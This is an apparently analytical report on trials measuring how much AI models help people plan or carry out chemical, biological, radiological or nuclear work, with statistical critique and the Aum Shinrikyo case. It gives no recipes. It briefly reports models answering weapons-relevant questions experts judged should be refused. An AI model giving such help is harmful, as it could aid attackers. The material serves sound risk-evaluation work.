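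A plan with 2.53 times the score isn't 2.53 times as likely to work, because a plan can improve from 20 to 50 marks out of 100 and still contain a fatal mistake, which leaves the attacker's chance of success unchanged. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

Anthropic also mentions a similar experiment from 2023 that found no significant difference between plans written with models and plans written with the internet alone. It attributes the change since then to better models, so a finding of no uplift can evidently go out of date in less than two years.

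### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

The best laboratory evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who worked mostly at the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

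Participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The laboratory provided equipment and materials but no protocols, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. Seventy-six participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

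Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a 95% chance of detection. Even so, the top of the interval is well below the fivefold increase they give as an example of an effect worth detecting. A very large gain is therefore unlikely for novices using those models, but the trial can't rule out a moderate one.

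The results showed signs of a moderate gain. People with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group.

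After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the chance of any benefit is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

Two earlier pilots were too small to support firm conclusions. In 2024, Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures and saw no uplift, but all of them did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave novices either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and found no significant difference. Anthropic's tasks were probably too easy to reveal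 uplift, since people who succeed without a model have little to gain from one. The full sequence in the Active Site trial was nearly too hard to reveal it, because almost everyone failed with or without a model.

Experts had expected a much larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. Virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Most forecasters also overestimated the group without models, so part of the error was about novices rather than AI. Anyone using a model's biology scores to predict how much it will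 help a novice chemist has to make the same sort of judgement with less evidence.

### Why good scores did not become laboratory success

One explanation is tacit knowledge, which was also a factor in past attempts to make weapons. Written advice can't easily teach someone how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample free of contamination. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique.

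Another possible explanation is that novices didn't know how to get the best out of the models. Expert biologists write most benchmark questions, using technical language and including the relevant details. A beginner may leave out important details and fail to notice a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

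The models were also sometimes wrong. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used a wrong combination. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method.

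If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. It also does not measure uplift by itself, since it comes only from the model group. Still, a good part of the apparent lack of manual skill was due to bad advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

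Models seem to have helped most with growing cells, a task that depends heavily on technique and for which they could give clear step-by-step instructions. They helped less with assembling DNA, where the user needed an exact answer and the models often got it wrong. So the difference between working on a computer and working in a laboratory isn't simply one between thinking and using one's hands.

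Some biosecurity researchers think that people overestimate tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them, because more than half the novices without models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But few completed all three core tasks, so learning one technique does not mean a novice can complete a project.

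### DualChem

Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry test, under a research agreement with the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemistry experts wrote them so that the same answer could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. More than 30 models averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%.

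People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry also took part, and their scores rose from about 32% to about 48% with a model's help. This is direct evidence that models can help people with chemistry relevant to misuse, rather than an inference from biology.

Sehwag doesn't report how many people or answers the 16-point gain is based on, or its margin of error. If each condition had produced 100 independent answers, the 95% margin on the gain would be about 13 points. With 1,000 answers, it would be about 4. Sehwag doesn't say whether the participants without a model could search the internet. If they couldn't, some of the 16 points might come from having any source of information at all, and the uplift over public tools would be smaller.

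Like the biology novices, the chemists may have done worse with the models' help than the models could do alone. They scored 48%, which is about average for a model and well below the best model's score, though the comparison depends on which model they used.

Sehwag also reports that models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use and still gave a substantive answer. This matters to developers who rely on joint safeguards for chemistry and biology. But an ambiguous question usually comes from someone with a legitimate reason to ask. A model that refused all such questions would be little use to chemists, so a high rate of answers doesn't prove that the safeguards failed.

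### Why the gains cannot be ranked

Whether AI appears to help more in biology than in chemistry depends on the choice of measure, as the table shows. The relative gain in accuracy was larger in biology, with novices in one trial about four times as accurate with AI and chemists in the other only one and a half times as accurate.

| Trial | Participants | Without models | With models | Gain in points | Ratio |
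|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology on a computer | Biology novices | about 5% | over 17% | about 12 | about 3.5 |
| Biology at the bench, all core tasks | Novices, half from biological fields | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Chemistry on a computer | Chemistry graduates | about 32% | about 48% | about 16 | 1.5 |

The gain on computer-based tasks is larger in biology as a ratio but larger in chemistry in percentage points. The ratio partly reflects starting scores, because chemists who already score 32% can improve at most about threefold, while novices who start at 5% could in principle improve twentyfold.

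The starting points differ because Zhang and colleagues gave biology questions to people who had studied English or philosophy, whereas DualChem's participants had degrees in the subject of the test. Philosophers might well gain more than chemists from using a model on DualChem questions, and graduate biologists might gain less than the novices did on the virology test. A fair comparison would need similar participants in the biology and chemistry trials, or participants with several levels of training in each.

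The tests may also differ in difficulty. Nobody has shown that a DualChem question is as hard for a chemist as a virology question is for a virologist, or that a point on one test brings someone as close to a weapon as a point on the other. Anthropic's figure of 2.53 can't go into the ranking either, because it compares experts' grades for long documents rather than success rates. The trials also used different models. Zhang and colleagues let people combine several models from 2025, while Anthropic's participants used one company's models without safeguards.

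*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity estimated or even whether AI made people better or worse. A developer that reports "fourfold uplift in biology" leaves out most of what a reader needs to compare the result with one from chemistry. Researchers can remove some differences between studies by using the same design in every domain, as Gupta and colleagues did for planning tasks with all four kinds of weapon.

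### From biology on a screen to chemistry at the bench

A developer that judges chemical weapons risk from a model's biology scores must assume that ability at computer-based tasks carries over to practical work, and that results in biology carry over to chemistry. The trials offer some support for the second assumption, at least for computer-based tasks, because models helped people with written questions in both subjects.

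The first assumption didn't hold reliably even within biology. Many of the same models were available in the computer-based study and the laboratory trial, but the gain was large in the study and uncertain in the trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The study and the trial also had different participants and tasks, so the setting may not account for all of the difference in gain.

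The gain from AI help may shrink by a different amount between written tasks and laboratory work in chemistry than it does in biology. Suppose that models triple novices' success on written biology tasks but raise it by only 40% in the laboratory. If models also tripled success on written chemistry tasks, a developer might assume another 40% gain in the laboratory. But the reduction varied even among the tasks that Hong and colleagues studied, because models seem to have helped more with growing cells than with assembling DNA. Chemistry involves different techniques and different ways of going wrong, so its reduction could be larger or smaller than any of these.

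The success rate without AI also matters, and nobody can infer it from a model's biology score. Anthropic's pilot and the Active Site trial both involved beginners doing laboratory biology, but nearly everyone succeeded in the pilot and nearly everyone failed the full sequence in the trial. A novice's chance of completing a practical chemistry task with only the internet might be anywhere between those two results.

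One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), is more optimistic about applying its results elsewhere. He finds the trial informative about many kinds of threat, partly because models' benchmark scores seem highly correlated across domains. But correlations between models' scores give little reason to think that a novice biologist and a novice chemist face similar practical difficulties.

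The laboratory trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one process. These steps differ between weapons, and even a perfect trial of laboratory skill in chemistry would not measure them.

### Whether newer models would do better

The laboratory result may be out of date, because the trial ended in August 2025 and developers have released several generations of models since then. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. If many people failed because of wrong advice, better advice should let more of them succeed, although some would then fail at a later step.

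METR's author adds that the trial may have understated what even the 2025 models could do. People take time to learn a new tool, and outside developers may need months to build software that makes a model more useful. An attacker could have longer than eight weeks to learn. But the participants had free access to a well-equipped laboratory and to models without the usual filters, and many attackers would not.

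There is less evidence about how quickly practical help is improving. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters, who, after seeing the results, expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected for their earlier optimism about AI, and Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected. Professional scientists still seem to get less help from AI with laboratory work than with other tasks. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers using AI heavily but benefiting less in the laboratory. In Reflection's small trial, most novices scored zero on a laboratory plan, which is another reason not to assume that every recent model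 makes beginners competent.

Developers are trying to make their written tests more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine laboratory work. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, benchmarks based on charts and images chosen for scientific papers may not capture the ambiguity of everyday experiments. A test like this should be a better guide to practical help in biology, but it would not be a better guide for chemistry, because a chemist's raw data look quite different.

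For now, the laboratory trial is poor evidence that a current model is safe, in biology or in chemistry. A repeat that found a large gain in biology would raise concern about chemistry too, because it would show that models can help beginners complete practical work they used to fail at. But the size of the added danger would depend on the weapon. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that a repeat found a fivefold gain, with 25% of participants succeeding with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, little more than double. That estimate covers accidents as well as attacks, and it can't be converted into a figure for chemical weapons.

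Laboratory trials are slow but not especially expensive by the standards of AI testing. METR's author says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. He suggests running such trials at least every six months to check whether written tests still predict what people can do. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model adds little. Adding chemistry would cost more, because researchers would have to design harmless tasks, equip a different kind of laboratory and find out how often novices succeed without AI. Some of that work is under way. Signature Science (2026), a US contractor, says it designs tests of how much AI models help people with laboratory work in both chemistry and biology.

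## One trial across all four kinds of weapon

Separate trials of biology and chemistry are hard to compare because their participants, tasks and scoring differ. In the July 2026 study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, Gupta and colleagues used one design for all four kinds of weapon. Working with or without an AI model, participants planned a chemical, biological or radiological attack, or the theft and smuggling of nuclear material, and experts graded the plans. The model gave "material uplift" only in radiological planning, and biology raised the least concern. Gupta and colleagues concluded that developers must evaluate each domain independently.

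Gupta and colleagues don't name the model, but it was probably Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, because Krishna and colleagues describe a Nemesys study of that model with the same pattern of results. They mention nearly 800 participants, while Gupta and colleagues count 527, so the larger figure may include people whose plans were unusable.

### Three groups and two kinds of uplift

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* has a single capability threshold for all four kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if its expert-level, interactive instruction would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", beyond what other public tools allow. Gupta and colleagues split this threshold into criteria for who counts as a non-expert, which attacks count and how much the model has to help.

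The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking what each person had studied, they assigned people to a suitable domain and then to one of three groups. One group had the model from the start. A control group had only the internet, through an ordinary search engine. A crossover group wrote a plan using only the internet on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. The first day lasted six hours and the second lasted four.

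This design separates the gains from two ways of using a model. Generative uplift is the gain from having the model while writing a plan from scratch. Gupta and colleagues estimated it by comparing the plans of people who had the model from the start with all the plans written without it, including the crossover group's first versions. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan. They estimated it by comparing each crossover participant's second version with the first.

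| Domain | Model from the start | No model | No model, then model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 | 47 | 45 | 137 |
| Biological | 49 | 45 | 45 | 139 |
| Radiological | 35 | 42 | 43 | 120 |
| Nuclear | 46 | 44 | 45 | 135 |

The totals add up to 531, four more than the 527 in the text. The difference is too small to change the conclusions.

A more important uncertainty is how participants were assigned to groups. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but they say only that they tried to give each group a similar mix of prior experience with language models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report how they randomised participants and who did the randomising, because poorly documented allocation is a leading source of bias.

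### How experts graded the plans

The experts grading the plans didn't know which came from people with access to the model. Facilitators had removed remarks that would have revealed this, such as references to the model's output. Some experts may still have recognised AI-assisted writing, but that could have happened in any of the four domains.

At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan. The technical experts judged the science, while the operational experts, who had studied terrorism or worked in the military, intelligence or law enforcement, judged practical matters such as whether security forces would stop the plot. If two experts disagreed widely, another expert also graded the plan.

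Technical experts scored each step for accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. Both panels also estimated the chances that the whole plan would lead to delivery of the weapon and that it would cause mass casualties. Graders scored each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded. A late step could therefore score well in a plan that would have failed at the start, and improving that step would not fix the earlier failure.

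For a domain to show material uplift, at least one of its roughly 20 to 30 measures had to improve in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a correction for testing many measures. It also had to be at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated chance. "Material uplift" can therefore mean better planning of a single step, without showing that the whole attack became more likely to succeed.

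Requiring both kinds of gain protects against a lucky result in one comparison, but less than it seems to, because the crossover group's first-day plans make up about half of the baseline for generative uplift and all of it for revisionist uplift. If that group happened to do badly on the first day, both gains would look larger than they were.

### Results by domain

The table shows the main results. The last two columns give the experts' average estimates for plans made with the model, using the lower panel average. Bracketed figures are thresholds that Gupta and colleagues set for each domain from records of past plots and nuclear thefts.

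| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | not rated |

"Expert-level" means the model's instruction was at least as good as that of someone with a PhD who is used to teaching non-experts. Gupta and colleagues sometimes describe the percentages as shares of plans and sometimes as shares of conversations with the model. Every domain exceeded their 10% threshold.

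In radiological planning, Gupta and colleagues emphasise the technical gains in plans written from scratch. Technical experts gave plans by people who had the model from the start a 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans that people had revised with it, even though the revisers had four more hours. Perhaps the revisers kept to a weaker approach they had chosen on the first day.

The model gave expert-level instruction about as often in chemistry as in radiological planning. Its help led to measurably better technical plans in radiological planning, but Gupta and colleagues found no technical uplift in chemistry. A search engine may already have supplied most of the chemistry that participants needed, or they may have failed to use what the model told them.

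Chemistry did show operational gains in revised plans, but these are hard to attribute to the model because no group revised its plans without it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) warns that people's results can change between two measurements simply because they are used to the task. The crossover group also had a second day to think. Operational experts gave revised chemical plans a 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans written with the model from the start. Revised plans also scored higher in biology (29% against 21%) and radiological planning (28% against 21%), as one would expect if extra time helped with the practical side. A fourth group, revising with only a search engine, would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of the second day.

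Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology or nuclear smuggling. They also found that, in at least one domain, the model significantly improved one kind of plan and made the other significantly worse. A trial of only one kind could have shown either a clear help or a clear hindrance, depending on the kind measured.

### What a biology-only test would have missed

If Amazon had run only the biological part of this study, it would have found no material uplift and low estimated chances of both delivery and mass casualties. A developer using that result as a proxy for the other weapons would have concluded that the model was not a serious concern for any of the four kinds, and would have missed the radiological problem.

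Amazon had tested an earlier model in roughly this way. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes how Nemesys asked the model 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems, and had three experts score each answer. The model answered 78 of the questions directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's CBRN threshold for biological threats. That conclusion was suitably narrow, but such a test could not have revealed a radiological problem like the later one.

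The automated tests would not have detected the radiological uplift either, because all those that Krishna and colleagues report for Nova 2.0 Lite are about biology or chemistry. If the study used that model, the trial with human participants is the only evidence of radiological uplift in their report.

Biology did exceed two of the criteria. The model gave expert-level instruction more often than the 10% threshold, and 96% of biological plans included at least one conversation with scientific or technical instructions, above a threshold of 70%. The other three domains exceeded both thresholds too, so although a cautious developer could have treated the biology results as a warning about every kind of weapon, Amazon could not have used that warning to decide where to add safeguards. The test for instructions was also very easy to pass, because a conversation counted if one of the model's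 responses contained at least one word typical of instructions, such as "procedure", and one scientific term, such as "gram".

Nuclear results would have been no better as a proxy for radiological ones. The nuclear results in this study showed no material uplift and a low rate of expert-level instruction, and a developer that let its nuclear work inform its view of radiological weapons, as OpenAI does, would have relied on those findings. Mostly the same experts graded both domains, so more generous grading by one panel is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the nuclear task was about smuggling, and a nuclear test with more physics might have been a better guide to radiological capability.

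A biology-only test would also have missed much of what the study found about chemistry. The rate of expert-level instruction was 50 percentage points higher in chemistry than in biology. If the percentages are shares of plans, the gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it isn't due to chance. Different experts graded the two domains, and the chemists may have had a lower standard for expert-level instruction, but a developer can't assume that without checking.

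### Whether uplift really differed between domains

Gupta and colleagues call uplift "domain-dependent" because one domain met the criterion for material uplift and three did not. They report no test that directly compares gains between domains.

The statistician Andrew Gelman described the problem with this kind of argument in a blog post. Gelman (2005), in *The difference*, points out that researchers often compare a significant effect with a non-significant one and try to explain the difference, without checking whether the difference is itself significant. *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, an article on teaching statistics, uses an invented example from a later paper of his. Drug A helps sick mice stay on a rotating rod for 25 seconds longer, with a standard error of 10 seconds. Drug B adds 10 seconds, also with a standard error of 10. Drug A's effect is significant ($p = 0.012$) and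 drug B's is not ($p = 0.32$). But the difference between the drugs is 15 seconds, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14,$$

so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

The same could be true of radiological and biological uplift. Suppose that scores vary equally among people with and without the model, and measure each gain in standard deviations of those scores. The standard error of a generative gain is then

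$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{with}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{without}}}}.$$

The standard error of the gain is about 0.20 standard deviations for radiological plans (35 written with the model and 85 without) and about 0.18 for biological plans (49 with and 90 without). The standard error of the difference between the two gains is about 0.27, so they would have to differ by more than half a standard deviation to be significantly different at the 5% level.

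As a hypothetical example using the trial's real group sizes, suppose the radiological gain was 0.7 standard deviations and the biological gain was 0.3. The radiological gain would be significant even after correcting for two dozen measures, but the biological gain would not be significant even without the correction. The difference between the two gains would not be significant either ($p \approx 0.14$). A developer that saw only whether each gain was significant would think the two domains differed more than the data could show.

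The study could easily have missed a moderate gain in biology. If the correction covered all 29 measures that the biological scoring scheme implies, an observed gain would have to be at least about 0.56 standard deviations to count as significant. The trial would then detect a true gain of 0.4 standard deviations on a given measure only about one time in five. Gupta and colleagues don't report how large a gain they could reliably detect in each domain. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing an uplift trial state this clearly.

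The remedy is to test the difference directly with an interaction test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that such tests need about four times as many people as a test of one overall effect. Gupta and colleagues had already met part of this requirement by recruiting separate groups for every domain. Doubling the groups, to about 1,060 people in all, would let them estimate the difference between two domains about as precisely as they can now estimate the gain in one. They could also run the comparison on the plans they already have, since even an imprecise estimate with a confidence interval would be more informative than none.

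The radiological gain may also be overestimated, because it comes from the smallest domain, in which only 35 people had the model from the start. Makin and Orban de Xivry note that small samples detect only large effects and tend to overestimate them. The gain may well be real but smaller than measured, which would bring it closer to the gains in the other domains.

If the radiological gain is real, a biology trial of this size would still have been a poor proxy, because it would have missed that gain whether the true gain in biology was zero or too small to detect. The reason for the miss is uncertain, and the best response depends on it. Developers need a separate radiological test if the model helps much more with radiological planning than with biology, but a larger biology trial might have been enough if it helps about equally with both.

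### How the ten-point rule treats difficult tasks

Part of the contrast between domains comes from the requirement that a gain be at least 10% of the scale, which here means ten percentage points. Technical experts gave biological plans made with the model an average 7% chance of delivery, so biology could not have met the requirement on that measure even if plans made without the model had averaged 0%. Nuclear smuggling could not have met it either, because the averages were 8% with the model and 9% without. In radiological planning they were 28% and 17%, which left enough room for a ten-point gain.

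The model could therefore have more than tripled the estimated chance of delivering a biological weapon, from 2% to 7%, without meeting the requirement. A rise from 18% to 28% in radiological planning, an increase of only about half, would have met it. Biology could also have shown material uplift on other measures, such as the accuracy of one step, but it did not. Still, the rule makes uplift harder to find when the whole task is very difficult.

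An absolute gain reflects the number of extra successes, but developers who apply the same cut-off to every domain are treating success with any weapon as equally bad. They test biology first because they believe success with a biological weapon would be worse, so to be consistent, they should use a lower cut-off for biology or report the ratio alongside the absolute gain.

The reliability thresholds have the opposite problem, because they differ by domain. The 23% chance of delivery for radiological plans is well above the radiological threshold of 7%, but would fail the biological threshold of 26% and the chemical one of 55%. The 7% chance for biological plans would have just met the radiological threshold. The experts' estimates put radiological planning well ahead of the others, but the pattern of passes and failures exaggerates its lead. The estimates also don't measure uplift, because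 they describe plans made with the model without comparing them with the control group.

### One scenario for each domain

Every participant in a domain worked on the same scenario, with a fixed weapon, target and budget. Any difference in results between domains could therefore be due to the particular scenarios chosen. Testing more scenarios in each domain would help separate the two effects, but adding participants to the same scenarios would not.

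Makin and Orban de Xivry describe a related mistake, in which researchers count repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. The number of participants determines how precisely a study measures uplift in one scenario, but a claim about radiological weapons in general depends on the number of radiological scenarios tested, and this study had one. The model might have helped less with a different radiological plot and more with a different biological one.

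The scenario fixed the weapon and target, so the study also couldn't show whether a model would steer an attacker towards an easier option. In practice, that might be one of the most useful things a model could do for an attacker, and nobody knows whether it would help equally with every kind of weapon.

The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios all had a lone attacker with $7,500 who aimed to harm at least 100 people at a public event. Such an attack is much smaller than a pandemic, and the risk of a pandemic is the main reason developers put biology first. A model could be of little use for an attack of this kind and still give dangerous help to someone attempting a much worse one.

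The nuclear scenario differs far more. The participant played a black-market smuggler with $75,000, ten times the others' budget, who had to obtain enough fissile material for one weapon and take it across a border. Gupta and colleagues consider operational help more important than technical help for this task, so the lack of uplift is weak evidence of whether the model could help a group with fissile material build a bomb.

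The minimum and maximum training allowed for participants also differed between domains. Chemistry and biology participants could be partway through a degree in the subject, and radiological participants could be partway through a physics degree with relevant courses. Nuclear participants could have taken no more than two courses in nuclear science. Gupta and colleagues required some training in the other three domains because people without it could not act on the model's advice. In the nuclear domain, they saw no useful difference between no training and a little, because introductory courses teach almost nothing about weapon design or smuggling. Each rule is sensible for its own domain, but the differences make the gains harder to compare.

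Running several scenarios in each domain would answer most of these objections. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who work on uplift trials and found that some are beginning to build standardised libraries of tasks. To show that uplift is domain-dependent, researchers would need to find that it varies more between kinds of weapon than between plots of the same kind. They could test this with a library that contained five plots of similar difficulty for each kind of weapon.

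### Plans that nobody carried out

No participant carried out any part of a plan, so the experts' estimates are projections, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge is an unavoidable limit of such research. The experts also gave chemical plans a much lower chance of delivery than past chemical plots had, and radiological plans a much higher chance than past radiological plots had. Real plotters differ from volunteers in many ways, so neither the estimates nor the historical rates are clearly wrong, but it would be unwise to read 23% as the chance that a real attack would succeed.

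Written plans may also overstate how much a model helps, as the Active Site laboratory trial suggests. Another weakness is that a model can make a plan longer and more fluent without making it more workable. The experts were instructed not to mark down brief notes that covered the necessary steps, which partly addressed this problem.

The control group may have had some AI help too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that search engines increasingly include AI-generated content, and that participants can use commercial AI tools outside the sessions. Either would make uplift look smaller than it was. The crossover group had the best opportunity to use outside tools, because its members left after the first day knowing what they had to plan.

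### Safeguards and the retest

It isn't clear how much the study measured the model's ability and how much its safeguards. Amazon's framework separates testing the limits of what a model can do from testing the protections Amazon then adds. Gupta and colleagues call their study a controlled pre-release evaluation. But Krishna and colleagues say the results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons confirmed that Amazon's existing safety systems worked in those areas, which suggests that at least some safeguards were active.

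If so, the pattern could also have arisen because the model knew as much about biology as about radiation but refused more biological requests. Developers have put more work into preventing biological misuse than any other kind, so one would expect refusals to be strongest in biology. A biology test would then be a particularly bad proxy, because the subject that developers test most would also be the one they protect best. The chemistry results suggest that refusals can't be the whole explanation, since the model gave expert-level chemical instruction very often. Gupta and colleagues have 6,829 conversations on record and could help settle the matter by publishing how often the model refused in each domain.

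Amazon's overall verdict is also hard to reconcile with the criteria. Krishna and colleagues report that the model remained below the company's CBRN threshold. Yet Gupta and colleagues had said that a properly run study establishes uplift if it finds that a model exceeds all the capability criteria at once, and the radiological results exceeded every one. The framework's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so on a literal reading one kind of weapon should be enough. Gupta and colleagues also wanted to see gains across several important steps, and the radiological gains may have covered too few. Neither team explains how it combined four results into one verdict. A single threshold for all four kinds of weapon makes this ambiguity likely, whereas a developer with separate ratings would have reported that the model exceeded the threshold for radiological weapons.

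Amazon responded to the result before wider release by training the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem, updating its content filters and increasing monitoring. Gupta and colleagues say that a follow-up test with the same criteria found the model below the thresholds, as Amazon's framework requires before release. They give no scores or group sizes for the retest, so it is unclear whether the model had become less helpful or the retest was too small to tell. A biology test could not have shown whether these changes worked, because the biology result was already below the threshold for material uplift before Amazon made them.

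## Past attempts to make chemical and biological weapons

The volunteers in Gupta and colleagues' study only wrote plans, and the novices in the laboratory trials worked with harmless materials, so evidence about real attempts to make weapons has to come from history. There is little of it, and nearly all of it predates useful AI. But it covers one group that tried hard to make both chemical and biological weapons, and it includes a database of several hundred plots.

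### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and became a cult that expected the end of the world. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that by 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, seems to have decided to hasten the apocalypse after the cult spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won almost no votes.

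The cult attempted a biological attack that same year. It tried to make botulinum toxin, then anthrax, then the toxin again, and sprayed what it had made from trucks near targets that included two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament. Members' accounts imply that they brewed about 450 tonnes of liquid for the toxin alone. But nobody appears to have fallen ill, including cult members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the police did not realise there had been an attack.

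Aum pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and eventually in place of them. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Aum's biological and chemical weapons programs had the same leader, the same money and roughly the same dozen insiders, which makes them the closest thing in history to a controlled comparison. In early 1994, an analyst who knew everything about Aum's biological work and nothing about its chemistry would have seen four years of failure and might well have judged the cult harmless. A developer makes the same kind of inference when it clears a model for chemistry because the model does badly in biology.

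### Why Aum succeeded with one weapon and failed with the other

Most of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The team's report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), covers both programmes.

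Danzig's own explanation is that the two sciences require different kinds of skill. At the launch of the study's first edition, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult could also buy the equipment and materials for its chemical work on the open market.

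The phrase "appropriately trained" matters because Aum's staff were better trained for their chemical work than for their biological work. Its leading chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry and worked in that field. Its leading biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, but the cult assigned him to work on bacteria. Comparing the two programs therefore holds money and leadership constant, but not expertise. A cult with a trained bacteriologist and a self-taught chemist might have had more success with biological weapons than with chemical ones.

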